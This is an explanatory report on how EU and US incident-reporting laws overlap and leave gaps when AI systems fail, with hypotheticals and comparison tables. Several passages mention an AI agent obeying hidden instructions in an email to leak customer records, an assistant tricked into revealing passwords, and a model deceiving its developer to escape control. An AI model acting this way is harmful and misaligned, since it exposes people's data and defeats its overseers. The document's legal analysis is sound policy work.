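# Overlapping AI incident reporting duties: how one failure comes to be reported to several authorities

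## What a reporting duty consists of and how two duties come to overlap

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority that something has gone wrong. Airlines, hospitals, banks and carmakers have long had such duties. Laws that the European Union, California and New York have adopted since 2024 also require companies that build or use certain AI systems to report certain failures. These laws did not replace the older ones, so one failure can oblige a company to report to a data protection authority, a cybersecurity agency, a financial or medical regulator and an AI regulator, each with its own form and deadline. Another failure, possibly a worse one, might not have to be reported to anyone.

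Reports matter because tests before release miss some problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual reasons: behaviour that emerges only in use, attacks, and uses that the developer never expected. Other fields have the same problem, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that governments collect reports in those fields of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not.

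### The parts of a duty

A reporting duty has six parts: who must report, the event that makes a report due (the trigger), the authority that must receive it (the addressee), the time allowed and when it starts to run (the clock), the content of the report, and the penalty for failing to report.

The duty to report a car crash in California has all six. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains it on the back of a form, the *Report of Traffic Accident Occurring in California* (2025). The driver must send the form to the DMV within 10 days if the crash injured or killed anyone or did more than $1,000 of damage to property. The form covers the people, vehicles, insurance policies, injuries and damage, whoever was at fault. A driver who does not file it can lose their licence. Reporting the crash to the police, the highway patrol or an insurer does not satisfy this duty. The DMV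 separately tells drivers to report to the police or highway patrol immediately if someone is hurt and no officer was at the scene. Even a minor injury can therefore lead to two official reports, in addition to any report the insurer wants.

Working out who must report an AI failure requires several definitions from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The most capable are classed as models "with systemic risk". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this class as covering models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and any others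 that the European Commission designates. A high-risk AI system is one that the Act subjects to strict duties because of its use, such as screening CVs and ranking job candidates, or because it is part of a regulated product.

Suppose that a software firm builds such a hiring tool on a large laboratory's model, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to recruit staff. The laboratory is the model provider, the software firm is the system provider, and the supermarket chain is the deployer. If the tool starts rejecting every applicant over fifty, each company has some of the information needed to explain why, and each has different duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and nineteen countries and found that every reporting obligation among them requires one actor to report on what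 is within its own control.

The trigger is legally the most important part, because a company that misreads it never reaches the other five. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't define "incident" on its own. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" by four kinds of harm, and the two state laws define a "critical safety incident" for frontier models, the most capable ones.

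Reporting periods differ in when they start as well as in how long they last. Under a pending US rule for critical infrastructure, the period starts when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). For a listed company's disclosure to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, the period starts with a determination the company itself makes, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. A company can therefore miss the deadline under one rule before the reporting period under the other has started.

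Many reporting duties lack a part, such as a deadline or a penalty. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that impose or recommend reporting. Only six set a deadline, and 19 state no consequence for failing to report. They argue that nobody can breach a duty that has no stated deadline. This is a little too strict, because a regulator could surely act against a company that waited a year under a rule to report "without undue delay", though a wait of nine days would be much harder to judge. India is the only jurisdiction in the sample that left out penalties on purpose, hoping that companies will come forward sooner.

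### Why the regimes exist side by side

Each body of law protects different people or things. An electricity supplier, for example, might answer its customers with an AI agent, a system that carries out sequences of actions through other software. If the agent read an email containing hidden instructions and followed them, it could send customers' records to a stranger and then lock the billing system for a day.

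Data protection law protects the people in those records, so its authority needs to know whose data leaked and whether the customers can still protect themselves. Cybersecurity law protects the service. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), the pending US rule is meant to send help to victims, find trends across sectors and warn others who may face the same attack. Such a warning could help other power companies, but it does little for a customer whose bank details a stranger now has. If the AI had been part of a medical device, medical device law would also have applied, to protect the patient from injury. AI law concerns the system itself, so its authority needs to know why the agent followed instructions in a stranger's email and whether it would do the same for the software firm's other clients.

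Nannini and colleagues conclude that the laws that apply to an agent depend far more on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects than on how it was built. A company therefore cannot work out its reporting duties from a technical description of the agent.

The regimes also multiplied because each agency wrote rules for the companies it already supervised. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts 48 federal regulations from 27 agencies that require reports of cyber incidents. Fifteen of these, from eight bodies, apply to finance. No bank is automatically subject to all fifteen, and GAO calls the requirements "potentially" duplicative. It compared the texts of the rules but did not count the reports that companies filed.

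### Duplicates, differences, conflicts and gaps

Two duties can require largely the same facts. In its reports to both the data protection authority and the cybersecurity authority, the electricity supplier would state when it discovered the attack, which systems the attacker reached and how the supplier has responded. The second filing is a duplicate report. The law firm Slaughter and May's commentary *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting* calls such multiple filings a common headache for organisations in the EU.

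Often, though, the authorities want different facts about the same event. Sidhu and colleagues compared three templates for AI incident reports. The European Commission's draft focuses on identifying the product, including its serial or batch number and software version. The framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers in more detail how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. A third template, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, adds technical documentation on the model and its data. The Commission's template covers harm to users, while the OECD's also covers harm to groups such as children and trade unions. The OECD and Georgetown templates are non-binding proposals, but they show that two reports on one failure can have little in common. Merging two such reports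 would produce a longer one and save the company less work than merging true duplicates would.

Some of the demands on companies conflict. A listed company may have to tell investors about an attack within days, while its engineers are still fighting it and don't want the attackers to read about it. Companies can reduce this conflict by disclosing the attack without saying how it happened. The conflict between explaining an incident and protecting privacy is harder to remove, because investigators need logs of what users typed, and data protection law is a reason to keep as few of those logs as possible. Fear of exposing trade secrets can also lead companies to report less, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents. The paper offers EU aviation law as a counterexample. Airlines and their staff must report, but the law requires authorities to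 remove identifying details and protects honest reporters from punishment.

Some events trigger no reporting duty. Many countries have no AI reporting rule and rely on channels they set up for data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime. Schwab and colleagues warn that even a severe AI incident may trigger no duty if it involves no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction. The hiring tool that rejects everyone over fifty involves none of these.

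Laws written for AI also leave gaps, because most of their triggers require that harm has already happened. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested the AI Act and SB 53 against scenarios in which a developer sees a danger but not the harm that results. For example, a model might give a user real help with a biological weapon. The developer can observe the conversation, but any attack would take place outside its systems, so it may never learn of the reportable event. SB 53 makes one clear exception to this requirement, for a model that deceives its own developer to escape control. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, no binding rule requires anyone to report a near miss.

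The same incident can lead to both duplicate reports and gaps in reporting. The electricity supplier might file three reports about the leaked records and none about the agent's tendency to follow instructions from strangers. Replacing the three reports with one would help the supplier's staff, but the authorities would learn nothing new about the agent.

### Five remedies for duplicate reports

The California crash is a convenient place to try the remedies out.

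A carve-out is a clause that withdraws or narrows one reporting duty where another law already requires a report. California's vehicle code would contain one if it excused drivers who had reported a crash to the police from also reporting it to the DMV. The DMV would then no longer receive drivers' insurance details, unless the police collected them.

A deference clause lets a firm satisfy one government's duty by meeting another government's equivalent standard. If the federal government kept a national crash register, for example, California could accept an entry there in place of its own form. Someone would first have to determine that the federal standard was equivalent, and reassess it whenever it changed.

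With a single channel, the reporter files in one place and the report is passed on to several authorities. The EU is considering such a portal, the single-entry point, which its cybersecurity agency ENISA would run. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many". "Once" is an overstatement, because the triggers, required contents and deadlines under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, would stay the same, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, another law firm's briefing.

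With a common form, everyone who reports answers the same questions in the same vocabulary. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) describes an example within one agency. In November 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added standard terms for attack techniques to its form so that it could compare reports and find links between incidents that looked unrelated. This mainly helps the people who read the reports, since those who write them save effort only when several authorities agree on one form.

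An authority that receives a report may share it with another authority, but sharing alone doesn't excuse the reporter from filing with both. California's DMV must record crashes that the police investigate and report, yet the driver still has to file. To remove the second filing, the rules must also say that the first report is enough. The pending US rule for critical infrastructure would do so in some cases. National Law Review describes an exception for companies that report to another federal agency with which CISA has an information-sharing agreement. GAO adds that the two reports would have to be substantially similar, so the company's lawyers would also have to check that they are.

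The table separates four burdens that a second reporting duty brings with it.

| Remedy | Second filing | Second form | Second deadline | Second legal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carve-out | Goes, or shrinks if the clause only narrows the duty | Same as the filing | Same as the filing | Stays: does the carve-out apply? |
| Deference clause | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes, once the other standard counts as equivalent |
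| Single channel | Goes | Stays unless the laws align their contents | Stays | Stays |
| Common form | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Sharing between authorities | Goes only if the law accepts the first report | Same as the filing | Same as the filing | Stays: is the first report enough? |

### What separate reports cost and what they protect

Several industry participants in panels that GAO held said that reporting to multiple agencies leaves them less time to respond to the incident itself. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, welcomed the EU's single-entry point for a similar reason. EUbusiness reported its view that entrepreneurs in a crisis are busy protecting customers and keeping the business running. These complaints come from the side that bears the burden, and neither group estimated the hours lost. They are still easy to believe, because the few employees who understand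 what happened are usually the ones repairing it.

Separate reports can also contradict one another without anyone lying. The Commission's template has a field for the date an incident ended. Sidhu and colleagues observe that this could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Two employees filling in separate forms could therefore give different dates, and the company may later have to explain the difference to a court.

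However, if only one authority receives a report, that authority may do nothing. The California DMV, for example, acts against an uninsured driver only if someone involved in the crash, or a representative, sends in the form within a year. A police report alone does not start that process, so an injured cyclist still depends on the second report, even though it seems redundant. An AI regulator might likewise be short of staff, misread a report, or prefer not to embarrass a national champion, but it cannot conceal an event that a data protection authority also knows about.

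How well this safeguard works depends on whether anyone compares the reports, and Schwab and colleagues found no rule in their twenty jurisdictions that requires an authority to combine reports from different providers or compare failures across models. Separate reports therefore offer some protection against an authority that ignores a serious event, but very little against a fault that looks minor in each report and proves serious only when the reports are combined.

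## Breach, cyber and product safety reports before the AI laws, 2016 to 2024

When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, companies there and in the US already had to report many leaks of personal data, cyberattacks and dangerous products. Only one of these older duties, the American crash-reporting order for automated driving, deals specifically with AI. The others apply to an AI failure when it causes an event they cover, such as a leak, an outage or an injury.

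### Leaked data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under Article 33, a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to also tell the people concerned without undue delay. A pending EU proposal would raise the threshold for reporting to the authority and extend the deadline.

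Under the GDPR, a breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, even if no hacker is involved. The electricity supplier whose AI agent sent customers' records to a stranger would therefore have to report the breach. The software firm that runs the agent is usually a "processor", which handles data on behalf of the supplier (the "controller"), and must tell the supplier but not the authority. So the authority gets its report from the supplier, which knows whose records leaked but may not know why the agent followed the instructions in the email.

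The United States has no general federal equivalent. California passed the first state breach law in 2002, and every state has had one since 2018. These laws require a business to notify residents whose data someone has acquired without permission, and most also require a report to the attorney general, at least for larger breaches. They usually apply only to listed kinds of data, such as a name together with a social security number. If a chatbot leaked a conversation about someone's divorce, the company might have to report it in Europe but not in most American states. Since January 2026 California has given businesses 30 days to notify residents, while some states require only notice without unreasonable delay.

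Hospitals and health insurers must also follow the federal breach rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which requires them to notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach involves 500 or more people, they must notify the Department of Health and Human Services at the same time, but they can report smaller breaches to the department after the end of the year. If a medical chatbot leaked ten patients' records in January, the department might not learn of it until more than a year later.

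### Outages and attacks

NIS2 covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Article 23 requires them to report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Curzon and Le Gassick, in *Understanding reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*, describe three stages. The organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours, stating whether it suspects a crime and whether the incident might affect other countries. It sends a first assessment of the incident's severity within 72 hours and a final report on the cause, typically within a month.

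Accidents count as incidents too. If the electricity supplier's agent locked the billing system by mistake, the supplier would have to judge whether a day without billing was severe enough to report. Curzon and Le Gassick note that NIS2 also lacks the GDPR's "one-stop shop", which lets a company deal mainly with one national authority. A supplier operating in several countries may therefore have to report to an authority in each.

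Banks, insurers and other financial firms follow a different law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 19 requires them to report major computer incidents to their financial supervisor. They must send the first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

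An early carve-out spares banks from reporting the same incident under both DORA and NIS2. Article 4 of NIS2 lifts the directive's reporting duty where a sector law has equivalent requirements, and DORA counts as such a law. If a bank's fraud-detection model suddenly blocked every card payment, the bank would therefore report only to its financial supervisor, which must pass the details on to the NIS2 cybersecurity authorities.

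The carve-out has two limits. Article 19 lets each member state require financial firms to send their reports to the NIS2 authorities as well, which would restore the second filing. DORA also leaves GDPR duties in place, so if the faulty model had exposed customers' transactions as well as blocking their cards, the bank would still have to report to the data protection authority.

American banks have a simpler duty under a rule that three federal regulators adopted in 2021. A bank must tell its main regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. The incident must have materially disrupted the bank's services or operations, or be reasonably likely to. The bank can report by email or phone, with no form to fill in. The rule also covers failures without an attacker, and the regulators gave a botched system upgrade as an example, so the card-blocking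 model's failure would probably qualify. The regulator would learn quickly that customers couldn't pay, but the rule doesn't require the bank to explain what went wrong with the model.

Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that any listed company must tell investors the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a material cyber incident. The company must do so on Form 8-K, under Item 1.05, within four business days of determining that the incident is material. The SEC defines a cyber incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's information systems that puts those systems or their data at risk. This definition can cover an accidental leak but not a model that merely gives bad answers.

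Two commissioners opposed the SEC rule when the SEC adopted it in July 2023, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026) reports that five financial trade associations petitioned the SEC over the rule in May 2025. The heading of the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) shows that they want the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. Mondaq's guide to the coming federal rule for critical infrastructure still lists the SEC duty as in effect.

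### Dangerous products

Medical device law comes closest to covering a wrong answer from an AI system. Under Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, a manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. If software that reads scans stopped recognising a type of tumour after an update, the manufacturer would have to report it even if nobody had attacked the software and no data had leaked.

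The MDR also covers near misses, because a serious incident includes a malfunction that "might have led" to death or serious harm. If a radiologist spotted the tumour the software missed, the manufacturer could still have to report. Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of a device's risks and benefits. This covers faults that look minor individually, at least within one manufacturer's products.

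A tumour missed by the software can look like an ordinary late diagnosis, so the manufacturer may never hear about it. If the manufacturer had stated in advance that the software misses one tumour in twenty, a miss within that rate may not count as a malfunction.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would likely do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

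In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered named manufacturers and operators to report crashes of driverless cars and of cars with systems that assist a human driver. The order applies to crashes in which the system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds, so a robotaxi that runs a red light without crashing doesn't have to be reported. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system caused the crash. This makes the duty unusually easy to apply, but it also brings in reports of robotaxis that someone else hit from behind. NHTSA amended the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, instead of one, and they report lesser crashes of driverless cars monthly.

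A 2023 crash shows how a second authority can help a regulator check a company's account. In October of that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. California's DMV, which issued Cruise's driverless permits, said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the DMV the full video. Either way, the DMV had another source to check Cruise's account against.

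The EU's newest product reporting duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026), and manufacturers file reports through a platform that ENISA opened the same day. The duty covers products already on the market, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026).

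Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. An actively exploited vulnerability is a security flaw that an attacker has already used. A severe incident is one that harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that lets malicious code in. For both, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, and one month after the 72-hour notification for an incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

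Suppose a manufacturer sells an AI assistant that runs on customers' own computers, and a researcher tricks it into handing over passwords. The manufacturer would not have to report the flaw because, according to Mondaq, a newly found vulnerability triggers no duty without evidence of malicious use. It could still report the flaw voluntarily under Article 15 of the Act, which covers ordinary vulnerabilities and near misses. Once a criminal used the same trick on a customer, the manufacturer would have 24 hours to report it.

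Many AI systems fall outside the Act, however. *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang, 2025) lists medical devices, motor vehicles and cloud services among the Act's exclusions. On cloud services, Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) explains that software that runs remotely is not necessarily a covered product, but remote processing is covered if an installed product by the same manufacturer needs it to work. A chatbot could therefore be covered when people use it through a downloaded app, but not when they use it through a website. This seems a poor way to decide who is told about an attack on the model, since the app and the website both use it.

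### The duties side by side

The table gives the main deadlines. All the duties are in force except CIRCIA, the pending US rule for critical infrastructure.

| Duty | Trigger | Who reports | Addressee | Clock | AI failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Art. 33 | Personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | Controller | Data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness | Leaked, lost or altered data |
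| GDPR Art. 34 | Breach with high risk | Controller | People concerned | Without undue delay | Serious leaks |
| NIS2 Art. 23 | Significant incident | Organisations in listed sectors | National cyber response team or authority | 24 hours and 72 hours from awareness, then one month | Attacks and severe outages |
| DORA Art. 19 | Major computer incident | Financial firms | Financial supervisor | 4 hours from classification (24 from awareness), then 72 hours, then one month | Attacks and major outages |
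| MDR Art. 87 | Actual or possible death or serious harm to health | Device manufacturer | National device authority | 15, 10 or 2 days from awareness | Injuries and dangerous medical errors |
| Cyber Resilience Act Art. 14 | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Product manufacturer | National cyber response team and ENISA | 24 hours and 72 hours from awareness, then 14 days from a fix or one month | Attacks on installed AI products |
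| State breach laws | Someone acquires listed personal data without permission | Business holding the data | Residents, often the attorney general | Varies, for example 30 days in California | Leaks of listed data |
| SEC Form 8-K | Material cyber incident | Listed company | SEC and investors | Four business days from finding it material | Attacks and leaks that matter to investors |
| US bank rule | Serious disruption of services or operations | Bank | Main federal regulator | 36 hours from determination | Major outages |
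| HIPAA | Breach of unsecured health data | Care providers and health insurers | Patients and health department | 60 days from discovery, longer to the department for small breaches | Leaked health data |
| FDA device rule | Death, serious injury or a malfunction likely to cause them | Device manufacturer | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | Injuries and dangerous medical errors |
| NHTSA order | Crash with automation on in the last 30 seconds | Named manufacturers and operators | NHTSA | Five days, or monthly for lesser crashes | Crashes |
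| CIRCIA (pending) | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | Critical infrastructure companies | CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief, 24 hours from payment | Attacks and the outages they cause |

### Wrong decisions that leak nothing

None of these duties covers the hiring tool that rejects every applicant over fifty. Several of these laws protect the "integrity" of data, but the tool leaves the applicants' CVs unchanged when it scores them wrongly, and its security works as intended. An AI agent does damage integrity if it overwrites correct records, for example by giving a thousand customers the wrong address. The GDPR covers alteration of personal data, so a security failure that let the agent do this could be a breach.

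Other laws forbid age discrimination in hiring in both the EU and the US, and the GDPR gives people rights over some fully automated decisions. But these laws rely mostly on complaints, and a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that everyone else over fifty was rejected too. The company that runs the tool could quickly find the pattern, but none of the older reporting duties requires it to tell anyone.

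### The 2023 study of duplicate federal reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) ordered the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to lead a council of federal agencies and tell Congress which cyber incident reports duplicated one another. DHS delivered its report in September 2023, eight months late, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024). Robert Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the council, told Bloomberg that "everybody is desperate for some harmonization" (Insurance Journal, 2023).

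The study found 45 federal requirements in effect, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more under consideration. *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, gives some of the study's examples. A telephone company that suffers an outage and a leak of customer records at once would have to report the outage to the communications regulator and the leak to law enforcement. A hospital might report a leak to the health department and, if the incident also affected a medical device, to the FDA.

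Simon and colleagues describe five ways in which the requirements differed:

- The threshold could be a "serious impact", a "substantial loss" or a "disruption", and under some rules the mere possibility of harm was enough.
- Deadlines in rules about national or economic security were usually hours or days, while those in privacy rules ran from a week to two months.
- The clock could start when the company discovered the incident, when it had reason to believe in it, or when it decided that the incident was reportable.
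- Security agencies wanted technical details of the attack, while privacy agencies wanted to know what information the attacker took and whom this could hurt.
- Some agencies ran web portals and others took reports by post, fax or phone. Very few accepted another agency's form.

The Department of Energy gives electricity companies only one hour to report, but the hour starts when the company determines that the incident is reportable. A company that took a week to decide could meet this deadline and still report later than a company that has 72 hours from when it first reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

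DHS recommended that most reports be due 72 hours after the company reasonably believed that a reportable incident had occurred, with shorter deadlines where public safety required them and longer ones for some data breaches. Agencies would adopt one definition of a reportable incident and one form, with shared core questions and extra modules for agencies that needed more. Companies could send a short first report and add to it later. DHS also wanted agencies to talk to one another before contacting a company that was still dealing with an attack, and it suggested a single portal for reports, according to The Record's *DHS floats single cyber incident reporting portal*.

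Some of this needed new laws, so DHS asked Congress to remove legal barriers to the shared definition, deadlines and form, to give agencies the power and money to collect and share the same data, and to exempt the reports from freedom of information requests. Companies had told the council they feared disclosure. The exemption might make them more candid, but it would also stop outside researchers from using the reports to find patterns the agencies had missed.

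Even if Congress did everything DHS asked, Simon and colleagues point out, companies would still have to comply with state and local laws.

### What has followed, and where CIRCIA stands

The main result so far is a proposed rule, which CISA published under CIRCIA in April 2024. GAO reports that CISA tried to build on the model definition and form from the DHS study. The proposal covers four kinds of substantial incident: a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on the safety of operations; a disruption of business; and a break-in through a supplier such as a cloud company. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to report, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

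The duty would overlap heavily with existing ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) notes that the 316,000 include 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that already report cyber incidents to the Pentagon. Both duties have a 72-hour deadline, so a contractor would have to describe the same attack to both agencies in that time unless the exception for reports to other agencies applied.

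CIRCIA requires any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident to pass it to CISA within 24 hours, according to GAO. The law, published on GovInfo, also requires agreements between CISA and other agencies to be public. But in 2024 agencies still shared reports by hand. CISA officials told GAO that they did not have enough staff or technology to handle the reports they expected, and that their budget did not cover an automated system for sharing between agencies.

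GAO counted 48 reporting requirements in 2026, slightly more than the 45 in the earlier DHS study, although the two may have counted differently.

CIRCIA defines a cyber incident as an event that jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority", according to National Law Review, and whether an AI failure qualifies would depend largely on that phrase. If an attacker's hidden instructions made the electricity supplier's agent lock the billing system, the event would fit the definition. If the agent locked it after misreading an employee's request, the supplier could argue that it had authorised the agent to use the system, so nothing unlawful had happened. CISA might therefore receive a report only of the attack, even though customers would face the same outage in both cases.

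CISA has missed three dates for the final rule: a statutory deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026, both listed by Infosecurity Magazine, and a third date in September 2026. On 1 October 2026 it sent the rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, where it was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk. The rule is likely to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review.

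Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies cannot check how well it fits until the government publishes the final rule. Until the rule takes effect, most private companies that report a cyberattack to CISA do so voluntarily.

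## The AI Act's reports and its carve-outs, 2024 to 2026

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as the hiring tool that rejects every applicant over fifty, to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The duty for models has applied since August 2025. The duty for high-risk systems was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that July left it applying to almost no systems until December 2027.

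### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
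- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) tries to make this definition usable. It counts ordinary faults, such as a misclassification, a drop in accuracy or downtime, as incidents or malfunctions. Whether a company has to report therefore depends mostly on the harm.

The threshold for health is fairly low, since a hospital stay or a temporary impairment of a bodily function is enough. The threshold for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be irreversible. The draft's examples include equipment that needs rebuilding, contaminated water and unrecoverable records. If the electricity supplier's AI agent locked the billing system for a day, the incident would not qualify, but it might if the agent destroyed the payment records and the supplier had no backup.

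Property damage must stop the owner from using the property for its purpose, and it should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. The second condition seems to add little, since property that no longer works has usually lost more than 5% of its value.

The Act does not require an infringement of fundamental rights to be "serious", although the OECD's otherwise similar definition does. However, the European Commission's draft says that companies should report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Charter also forbids age discrimination, so the hiring tool would probably qualify, unless the employer could justify an age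 limit for the job.

A reporting threshold based on scale works only if someone adds up the cases. According to a comparison of the AI Act and California's SB 53 cited by Schwab and colleagues, neither law has a mechanism for this. If forty employers each complained to the software firm about one rejected candidate, every complaint could look too small to report.

A fault can also cause harm through a human decision. Under the draft, a fault caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. This covers harm that results when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan, or when an employer interviews only the candidates that a tool has passed. It does not cover harm that results from a user's unexpected error, such as a recruiter uploading the CVs for a different job. Following the tool's ranking is not such an error, because the provider intended recruiters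 to use it that way.

### Deadlines, and what the deployer must do

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, where a suspected link is enough, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

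The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which is roughly an unlawful act that harms people's shared interests in several member states. According to the draft guidance, the infringement must also be a serious incident. If the supermarket chain used the biased hiring tool in four countries, the software firm might have two days to report it, compared with ten days for a death. The biased tool does not seem more urgent, since a system that has killed one person could kill another.

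The start of the reporting period is also unclear. Under Article 73, the period runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the supermarket noticed the problem and told the software firm ten days later, a strict reading would leave the firm five days to report. Under the draft guidance, the period starts when the provider itself becomes aware, which suggests that the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer has to file the report.

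Article 73 alone can create duplicate reports, because reports go to the authority of each member state where the incident occurred. An incident in all four of the supermarket's countries could require four reports. Each authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and immediately notify the Commission. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies.

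After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could hide the cause. The European Commission lists software updates and edits to log files among such changes. A software firm that wants to repair its hiring tool quickly therefore has a reason to contact the authority well before the fifteenth day.

Deployers have a shorter deadline. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. In the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The supermarket would then have to explain a fault in software it did not write. If the provider answers, the authority still receives reports from both companies, which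 makes it harder for the provider to play down the problem.

On the European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a company gives both the date it detected the incident and the date it realised the incident was reportable. An authority could use the two dates to see how long the company took to decide. The company also lists which other authorities it has already told, and under which law. According to the law firm Freshfields' briefing *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), this information helps authorities understand how other regimes are handling the same event. Providing it does not excuse the company from any report.

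### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to incidents that result from a model's development as well as from its use.

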